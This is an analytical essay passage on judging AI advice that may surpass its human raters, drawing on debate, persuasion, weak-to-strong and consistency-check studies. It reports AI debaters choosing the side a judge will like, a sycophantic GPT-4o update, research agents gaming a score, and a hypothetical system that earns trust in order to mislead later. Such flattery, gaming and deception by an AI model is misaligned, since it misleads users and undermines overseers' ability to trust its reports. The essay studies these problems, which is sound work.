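Carro and colleagues' result is weaker than the 16-point gain suggests. People chose between two statements, so guessing would give 50%, and the debate group started below that and ended not far above it. Confident answers were right more often. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61% of all answers given after a debate were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Participants who discussed their answers in small groups after the debate did no better than before the discussion. Among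 AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance.

The judge may also fall too far behind the debaters. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Joshua Engels and co-authors compared oversight methods in four games in 2025 and found that every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

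The questions behind these accuracy figures all had known answers, and none asked what someone should do. An earlier study by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, did have language models debate 145 moral dilemmas and disputed opinions before an AI judge. These had no agreed answers, so the researchers couldn't measure whether the debates improved the judge's decisions. The models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held, but a separate AI model that compared arguments in pairs rated those against a debater's own position as better. When the debaters could choose a side, they tended to pick the one they thought the judge would like.

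A debate about the loan could still help with part of the problem. It might show that the adviser who would pay the rent and the one who would refuse disagree only about whether the brother would move in with his parents, which the man can check. If the advisers agree on everything that will happen but still disagree about how much the man should give up for his brother, the rater has to decide that without help.

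### Errors that neither side can find

A debater can know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to show where. Suppose an adviser argues in 100 small steps that the man should sell his house and buy another with his brother. Each step looks 99% certain, and the conclusion needs all of them. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that every step is right is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

So the argument probably contains a mistake. But if the judge asks the opposing adviser to point to it, any step he picks has only about a 1% chance of being wrong. The judge examines that step, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the opposing adviser has no answer. AI safety researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The adviser who made the argument may not know where the mistake is either, so questioning her won't reveal it.

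*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a debate in which one debater breaks the argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. The first debater can then challenge the estimates. The paper proves that the honest side can win without much more computing power than its opponent, but the guarantee that it can win with a correct answer requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the estimates change slightly.

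The 100-step argument isn't stable. If each step were 99.9% certain instead of 99%, the chance that all of them were right would rise from 37% to about 90%, and nobody can tell whether a remark about a brother is 99% or 99.9% certain. Advice with several separate reasons behind it is more stable. The man could doubt that his brother feels ashamed and still have good reason to pay the landlord directly, because then he knows where the money goes.

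### Being taught and being persuaded

A rater who changes her mind after an explanation or a debate may have learned something, or the other side may just have argued well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured how much skillful argument can change people's minds. In their experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In most conversations, the persuader defended a position on a British political issue, and people rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after.

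The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They moved people 8.3 points towards their position, compared with people who had chatted about something else. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

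The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters, who by then had also had coaching. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people changed their views than the number of accurate claims. People also had almost no idea which persuaders were misleading them, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with people's impression that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were linked to the feeling of having learned a lot just as strongly as true ones, so a rater's sense that she has learned something is poor evidence that she has.

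In Rahman and colleagues' study, when a single adviser contradicted someone's first answer, people switched 75% of the time if the adviser was right and 51% if it was wrong. Treating these as a hit rate and a false alarm rate gives a sensitivity of about 0.65. In Berger and colleagues' data, where people mostly saw an answer without reasons, sensitivity was 0.43 and people switched far less often. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but argument seems to have made people much more willing to switch and only slightly better at knowing when to. Debate partly protected people from abandoning correct answers. Among those who accepted the scientific consensus, about 13% of correct first answers turned wrong after a debate, compared with 36% after a single adviser.

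People may also defer to the AI just because they believe it knows more than they do, a risk that *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes. A rater who does this is judging the adviser, so her approval gives no further evidence about the quality of the advice.

A researcher can separate teaching from persuasion by giving the rater new cases to solve without help, as Schut and colleagues did with the grandmasters. Someone who has only accepted a conclusion will have nothing to apply to the new cases. In a similar test by Carro and colleagues, some participants answered a question after a debate about a different claim on the same topic, and 58.4% were right. The researchers suggest that the benefit of the debate carried over, but the true figure could easily be 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

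In the loan case, the researcher could ask the rater to advise a woman whose friend already owes her money for a holiday and now wants her to guarantee a lease. If the rater asks who else would be affected and separates helping the friend from guaranteeing the lease, she has probably learned more from the advice than that the man should pay his brother's landlord. The researcher could also give her a bad argument for the conclusion she now accepts, to see whether she rejects the argument.

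Passing these tests would show that she had learned a way of thinking, but not that it was a good one. A recruit to a cult can also apply its teachings to new cases. In the chess study, AlphaZero's strength was a reason to believe its lessons were worth learning, but an adviser on family matters has no comparable record.

Another possible test is whether the change lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The decline could mean that the persuasion wore off, but people also forget things they were properly taught.

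### Advice that no explanation could make him accept

If a man hears every good explanation and still rejects a piece of advice, some philosophers would say that, in some cases, the advice was never wiser for him. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton argues that what is good for a person must be something he would find at least somewhat attractive if he were rational and well informed. Railton's reason is that something that did not appeal to him at all, even then, would be too remote from him to count as *his* good.

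Railton thinks something can be good for a person who doesn't want it. In one of his examples, a traveler called Lonnie feels ill and wants milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make it worse. If he knew, he would want his present self to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him even though he doesn't want them now.

Much then depends on the conditions under which a person must find something attractive for it to be good for her. If hypnosis counted, nearly anything could be good for anyone. In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), Connie Rosati argues that something is good for a person only if she would care about it for her actual self under certain improved conditions. It must also be true that now, when she is awake, calm and thinking clearly, she would care what she would want under those conditions. The man has reason to care what he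 would want if he knew why his brother avoids him, but not what he would want after hypnosis.

The argument about advice goes as follows:

1. Something is good for a person only if he could come to care about it under suitable conditions.
2. Advice about his own life is wiser for him only if it gets him more of what is good for him.
3. Some advice aims at a result that he couldn't come to care about under any suitable conditions, however well someone explained it.
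4. That advice is not wiser for him.

The conclusion applies only to what the advice aims at, not to how it works. Lonnie might never understand dehydration and still want to feel better, so he can have good reason to follow a doctor whose explanation he can't understand. The argument also leaves out what the man owes other people. Paying the rent might be the right thing to do for his brother even if it did nothing for the man himself.

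Other philosophers reject the first step, because a person may be unable to see his own good. Suppose the man grew up believing that needing anyone is a weakness, and no explanation makes him care about being close to his brother. He seems to be missing something good, and his inability to see it seems to be part of what is wrong. Railton and Rosati could answer that he would care under suitable conditions, for example if he could clearly remember his brother's company. Critics can then ask whether someone who had to change that much would still be speaking for the man as he is. If no amount of knowledge or clear thinking would make him care, one side holds that closeness is good for him anyway, and the other that it is good for most people but not for him.

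A rater can't settle whether advice would be good for him by hearing it explained once and seeing whether he accepts it. His refusal would count against the advice only if every good explanation had failed under conditions he would trust, and nobody can try them all. But he can ask an adviser what she thinks he would come to care about, and why. If she replies that he couldn't see the point of the advice under any conditions, then on Railton's and Rosati's view he has a reason to doubt that following it would be good for him.

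## What human ratings can show about an AI system wiser than its raters

AI developers show raters a few replies and ask which is best, rather than asking what would be good for a person under ideal conditions. They use the answers to choose among replies, train models, and decide whether a new version is ready for release. Ratings can help with all three even if the system has better judgment than its raters. How much they help depends on the kind of mistakes the raters make.

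### Picking the top-rated reply

Suppose an AI system writes several replies to the man about his brother, a rater scores them, and the man gets the one with the highest score. Put quality on a scale where the system's average reply is at 0 and one unit is one standard deviation, and suppose that the rater's own replies would average 0 too. Assume also that quality and ratings are jointly normal. Roughly, this means that both follow bell curves and that each extra point of rating goes with the same average increase in quality. The expected quality of the top-rated reply is then

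r × m(n)

Here r is the correlation between ratings and quality, n is the number of replies, and m(n) is the average highest value among n random draws from a bell curve.

| Replies to choose from | Perfect rater | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.32 |

A rater with r = 0.5 picks the better of two random replies 67% of the time. With r = 0.1, she does so 53% of the time, barely better than chance, but her choices still improve the man's advice a little. Real correlations can be nearly that low, like the 0.17 that Si and colleagues found for the effectiveness of AI-written research ideas. With that correlation, choosing the reply she rates highest out of 16 improves quality by about 0.30 standard deviations.

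These figures keep rising with the number of replies because the formula sets no limit on the quality the rater can recognize. Suppose instead that she judges perfectly up to +1 but can't tell replies above that apart. Of 100 replies, about 16 will be above +1. She picks one of those at random, so her pick averages about +1.5, while the best of the 100 averages about +2.5. With 1,000 replies, her pick still averages +1.5, but the best averages +3.2.

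She does worse if she dislikes replies above her ceiling because they seem cold or naive. She then picks a reply close to +1, and having more replies to choose from only brings her pick closer to +1. That is still better than the reply she would have written herself, which is at 0. The man therefore gains whether her ratings are noisy, stop rising at a ceiling, or are lower for the best replies. A developer would be wrong to ignore ratings just because the system is wiser than its raters.

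Ratings are much less useful for measuring how good the system has become. If two versions write only replies above +1, a rater who can't tell such replies apart will prefer each version about half the time, as she would if they were equally good. The developer could ask people who are probably better judges, such as experienced debt counselors. If they consistently prefer one version, the first rater missed a real difference. If they also split evenly, either the versions are equally good or the counselors can't see the difference either.

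The calculations also leave out replies that are unusually good at pleasing the rater. Suppose that 1 reply in 100 is so flattering that she rates it above all the others, although its quality is −1, and that her ratings of the rest have r = 0.5. Among 16 replies, there is a 15% chance of at least one flattering reply, and the average quality of her pick is +0.60. Among 100, the chance is 63% and the average is −0.18, which is worse than her own reply would have been. More replies help at first but eventually hurt, because a flattering one is more likely to be among them. Training carries the same risk, since it makes a model write more of whatever raters reward.

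### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It didn't report an experiment that isolated the effect of the buttons, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

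Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the version based on the users' reaction and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI had thus used users' approval both as a reward in training and as a test of the result. If a model learns to please people in ways that don't help them, asking similar people whether they are pleased is unlikely to expose the problem. The expert testers were a more independent check, although they couldn't say exactly what was wrong. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns like theirs block a release even when the metrics look good. This will sometimes delay a good model, because a tester can also feel uneasy about advice that is better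 than her own.

The episode shows that ratings can push a model in a bad direction. It doesn't show what happens when a model is wiser than its raters, because people could recognize this flaw. Within two days of the full release, the company knew from early use and feedback that something was wrong. If nobody could recognize a flaw in a system's advice, having more users would not lead to more complaints about it.

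### Students that outperform their teachers

A model trained on a rater's judgments doesn't necessarily copy all her mistakes. Suppose a teacher marks a random tenth of a pupil's sums wrongly. A pupil who already half understands addition will learn to add correctly, because no other rule he knows fits the marks as well. But if the teacher always forgets to carry the one, he may learn to make the same mistake.

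In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a small AI model in the role of the human rater. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, mistakes included. They then trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers, and calculated

share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

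where each term is a model's accuracy. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 62%, and the student trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered 10% of the gap.

Students beat their teachers on almost every task. On 22 sets of language questions, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the teacher was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing. On the task most like rating advice, predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people had preferred, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

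The paper gives two reasons why human raters might be worse teachers than these results suggest. First, the larger models had already read a lot of text by people who could do the tasks well, so the labels only had to bring out what the models knew, but nobody has written down advice wiser than any human's. Second, a future system may be very good at predicting people, so it could learn to give the answer a rater would approve instead of the answer that is good. The larger models in the experiment may have been less able to imitate a small model's errors.

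A theoretical analysis by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, supports the worry about systematic mistakes. In their mathematical model, a student's accuracy improves at first during such training, then levels off at a point that depends on the teacher's bias. If raters only made random mistakes about the loan advice, a capable model could overcome them. But a shared liking for approval is a bias, and adding raters who share it wouldn't remove it.

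Other researchers have tried to remove bad labels before training. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a small network that uses a teacher model's internal activity to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct. Student models trained only on the labels predicted to be correct did about as well as students trained on correct answers, and sometimes better, on general knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles. Developers can't read a human rater's internal activity this way. They could use her past ratings to learn when to trust her, but they would presumably need to know already how good the advice she rated was.

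Success on one set of ratings may also fail to carry over to another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained "student" models to predict which reply people prefer, using labels from a weaker "teacher" model, and then tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset it had trained on and by 0.52 on another. The researchers then developed a remedy that keeps the student's internal representations close to what they were before training. This improved results overall, but one student still gained 0.33 points on its own dataset while falling 2.61 points below its teacher on another. A developer who tested the model only on more advice of the same kind could miss such a drop.

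In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 research how to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. On a dataset of preferences between chat replies, two of the human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap after seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score calculated from the correct labels, which they couldn't see. People rating wise advice have no such score. The agents also found ways to raise their score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on a larger Claude model with Anthropic's own training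 system, accuracy improved by 0.5 points, which could be chance. The researchers suspect that they applied the method badly and that a better version might still work.

### Looking for contradictions

Developers can also test a system without asking anyone whether its advice seems good. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed one way in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They asked a system related questions and looked for answers that couldn't all be right. A chess program gave conflicting evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get worse over time, which is impossible. A person can tell that at least one of those forecasts is wrong without knowing the correct one.

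In a follow-up, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and other colleagues measured contradictions by how much a trader could win by betting against the system. Suppose it gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election. It should be willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the first candidate wins, and the same for the second. A trader who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Language models that were more consistent by such measures tended to forecast more accurately.

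A tester could check advice for contradictions by replacing the brother with a sister, or reordering the man's facts, and seeing whether the recommendation changes. But the woman who always refuses loans would pass every such test. A system can likewise give consistent advice that is wrong, so checking for contradictions exposes only some of its mistakes.

Piran tries to deal with this by changing the case in ways that should affect the advice and in ways that shouldn't. A good adviser should reconsider if the landlord's letter turns out to be forged, but not if the man only asks again more insistently. The system gets credit for sticking to its recommendation only if that recommendation was adequate to begin with. If the case requires the system to ask a question and it gives an important instruction without asking, it fails that stage, even if the instruction happens to be right.

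The panel that sets the standard would also decide in advance which changes matter. A system could propose something the panel hadn't thought of, and raters who didn't know its source would judge whether it met the panel's conditions. Advice that nobody on the panel would have produced could therefore score well, but advice that only looks wrong because the panel's conditions are mistaken could not. Piran accepts that the scores measure performance against a stated standard and don't rank wisdom in general.

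### Forecasting records

People can test part of an adviser's judgment by checking its forecasts against events. A developer could ask a system how likely tenants with various debts are to lose their homes within six months, then compare its answers with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For an event that happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. If the system beat its raters over many such questions, they would have good evidence that it knew more about evictions than they did, without having to follow its reasoning.

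Advice mostly depends on forecasts that are harder to check. The man needs to know what will happen if he pays and what will happen if he refuses, but he will be able to check only one of those forecasts. Even a perfect forecasting record would not show whether the system has good values, and the same is true of a human adviser.

### The 2026 roadmap for testing moral competence

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues set out how to test whether language models are morally competent. They identify three obstacles. A model might imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem. Moral decisions depend on many considerations, moral and otherwise, whose relevance varies with context. People around the world also have different moral views, so a model they all use needs a different standard from one that serves a single community.

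Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory tests. For the loan, a tester might write a case that resembles many published stories about irresponsible brothers but includes one fact that changes the answer, such as the man's agreement to treat the earlier loans as wages. A model that was only repeating familiar advice would probably miss it. Whether a model is only repeating advice matters most when it will decide many cases that nobody reviews. An article from UAB, a co-author's university, gives the example of allocating organ transplants and quotes the co-authors' view that evidence of competence is likely to be "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

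These tests would improve on many current ones. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar note in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. A model wiser than the people it was compared with would lose points on the cases where it was right and they were wrong.

People still have to write the new tests, though, and decide which considerations ought to change the answer. They can find out whether a model responds to something they know matters, such as the wages. If a model responded to something important that no tester had thought of, its answer might look like a mistake. Johnson and colleagues argue that an evaluation of wisdom should also examine the reasoning, because an answer can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. This helps only if the displayed reasoning actually produced the answer, and they cite evidence that models often make up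 plausible explanations instead.

### Mathematical proofs and alignment research

In mathematics, people can sometimes accept work by a system that surpasses them without relying on their impressions of it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, they cover 372 families of results and include solutions to hundreds of open questions. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step, so a mathematician can run the check even on a proof they could never have found and can't follow.

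About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Readers have to find any mistakes in the rest themselves. The day after the release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. Even a successful check doesn't show that a result is new or that the question was worth answering. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the proofs. The group holds that people still need to understand such arguments and check them together, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

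Evaluating alignment research is partly like checking mathematics and partly like judging advice. Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Sometimes they only have to see whether a number, such as a benchmark score, went up. In ordinary science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a theory's predictions came true. In what he calls conceptual research, they have no predictions to test or formal proofs to check, so they can only think about an argument and decide whether it is good. His examples include early proposals for supervising AI systems and the overall case that a new system is safe to use.

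He also distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A detective finds a detailed, consistent alibi convincing partly because he knows that an ordinary person gave it. If he thought the suspect was a superintelligence that could invent a perfect alibi for anything, the same alibi would be very weak evidence. Similarly, the better an AI system is at writing convincing arguments, the more a rater has to know about how it works and what it is trying to do to judge them.

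Carlsmith still sees some hope, because he thinks people can study evaluation itself by experiment. Researchers could plant errors in philosophical arguments and see which methods of supervision catch them. They could also train a system on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check, to estimate how it would do on problems they can't. But people can plant only errors they can think of, so a method that catches them all might still miss a mistake that only the system could understand. The estimates are also reliable only if the system behaves the same way whether or not researchers can check its work. Carlsmith therefore thinks it is essential to detect when systems deliberately mislead their developers and to prevent it.

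Anthropic's own research illustrates the gap between the kinds of work he describes. In August 2026, Anthropic reported having Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of problems such as deception and sycophancy, but acknowledged that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging". A higher score shows that a training method worked on the benchmark, but someone still has to do the conceptual research of judging whether the benchmark measures what matters.

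Human experts can sometimes tell that AI research is not good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers written for the NeurIPS conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The sample is small, and people who have spent months on their own answer may judge someone else's too harshly. If the authors were right, the agents' work was still at a level experts could judge, so the rejections don't show that these experts could recognize work better than their own.

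### Whether to defer to a wiser system

People with good reason to think an AI system was wiser than they were would have to decide whether to follow it when they disagreed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, which he calls the principle of epistemic deference. He defines a superintelligence as a system that far surpasses people in almost every intellectual field, so its beliefs would probably be truer than theirs on most topics. Bostrom applies the principle to values as well as facts. Because people have been badly wrong about morality in the past and probably still are, he would rather have such a system work out what they ought to want than make their present views permanent.

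If someone knows that an adviser is right more often than he is, he will usually do better by adopting her opinion. But he has access only to what the adviser says, and a system can know the truth without telling it. Suppose that, when a system disagrees with the man, it is right 90% of the time if it is honest and 10% of the time if it is trying to mislead him. If he is 95% sure that it is honest, its advice is right with probability

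0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

If he refused all advice he can't check and kept his own opinion in these disagreements, he would be right at most 14% of the time. But if following bad advice would do him ten times as much harm as following good advice would do him good, he should follow it only when the chance that it is right is above 10/11, or about 91%. The system's advice is less reliable than that even if he is certain the system is honest. So he could reasonably follow its suggestion about how to start a conversation with his brother but not its advice to sell his house.

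People who would withhold trust from a system they can't check doubt that anyone could reach 95%. A system that wanted to mislead people later would have reason to give them good advice now, so a long record of good advice is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. The system's values may also be a cognitive island, with no outside test that its users could understand. These skeptics think people should use such a system where they can confirm its work, and let it decide more only as they find better ways to inspect what it is trying to do. They accept that people will sometimes reject good advice, because people can usually ask for it again later but may not be able to take back control from a system that has misled them. This reasoning is weaker when waiting is also dangerous, as it would be if the brother faced eviction tomorrow.

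Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, takes a position between these. The company hopes that if Claude comes to see further than people do, it will use legitimate dialogue and argument to help them see further too. Anthropic also wants people to be able to trust Claude based on the evidence they have, even where Claude has better evidence. Claude may reach unusual conclusions when it discusses ethics, but it should strongly favor conventional behavior when it acts.

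Someone has to decide what counts as legitimate. In a critique of Anthropic's public texts, *Governing AI through character* argues that they accept some disagreement by Claude as open-minded and class other disagreement as misalignment. It also argues that the company makes many of these judgments in advance, when it chooses principles, labels and thresholds. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that users can't easily tell whether a system has taught them something or only persuaded them, either.

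Dialogue can also fail when a system is honest and right. If its advice about the brother depends on patterns in thousands of families that it can't put into an argument the man can follow, he may remain unconvinced. He would still have a reason to follow the advice under Bostrom's principle, but Anthropic's approach is that Claude should leave the decision to him, even though he may reject advice that is right.
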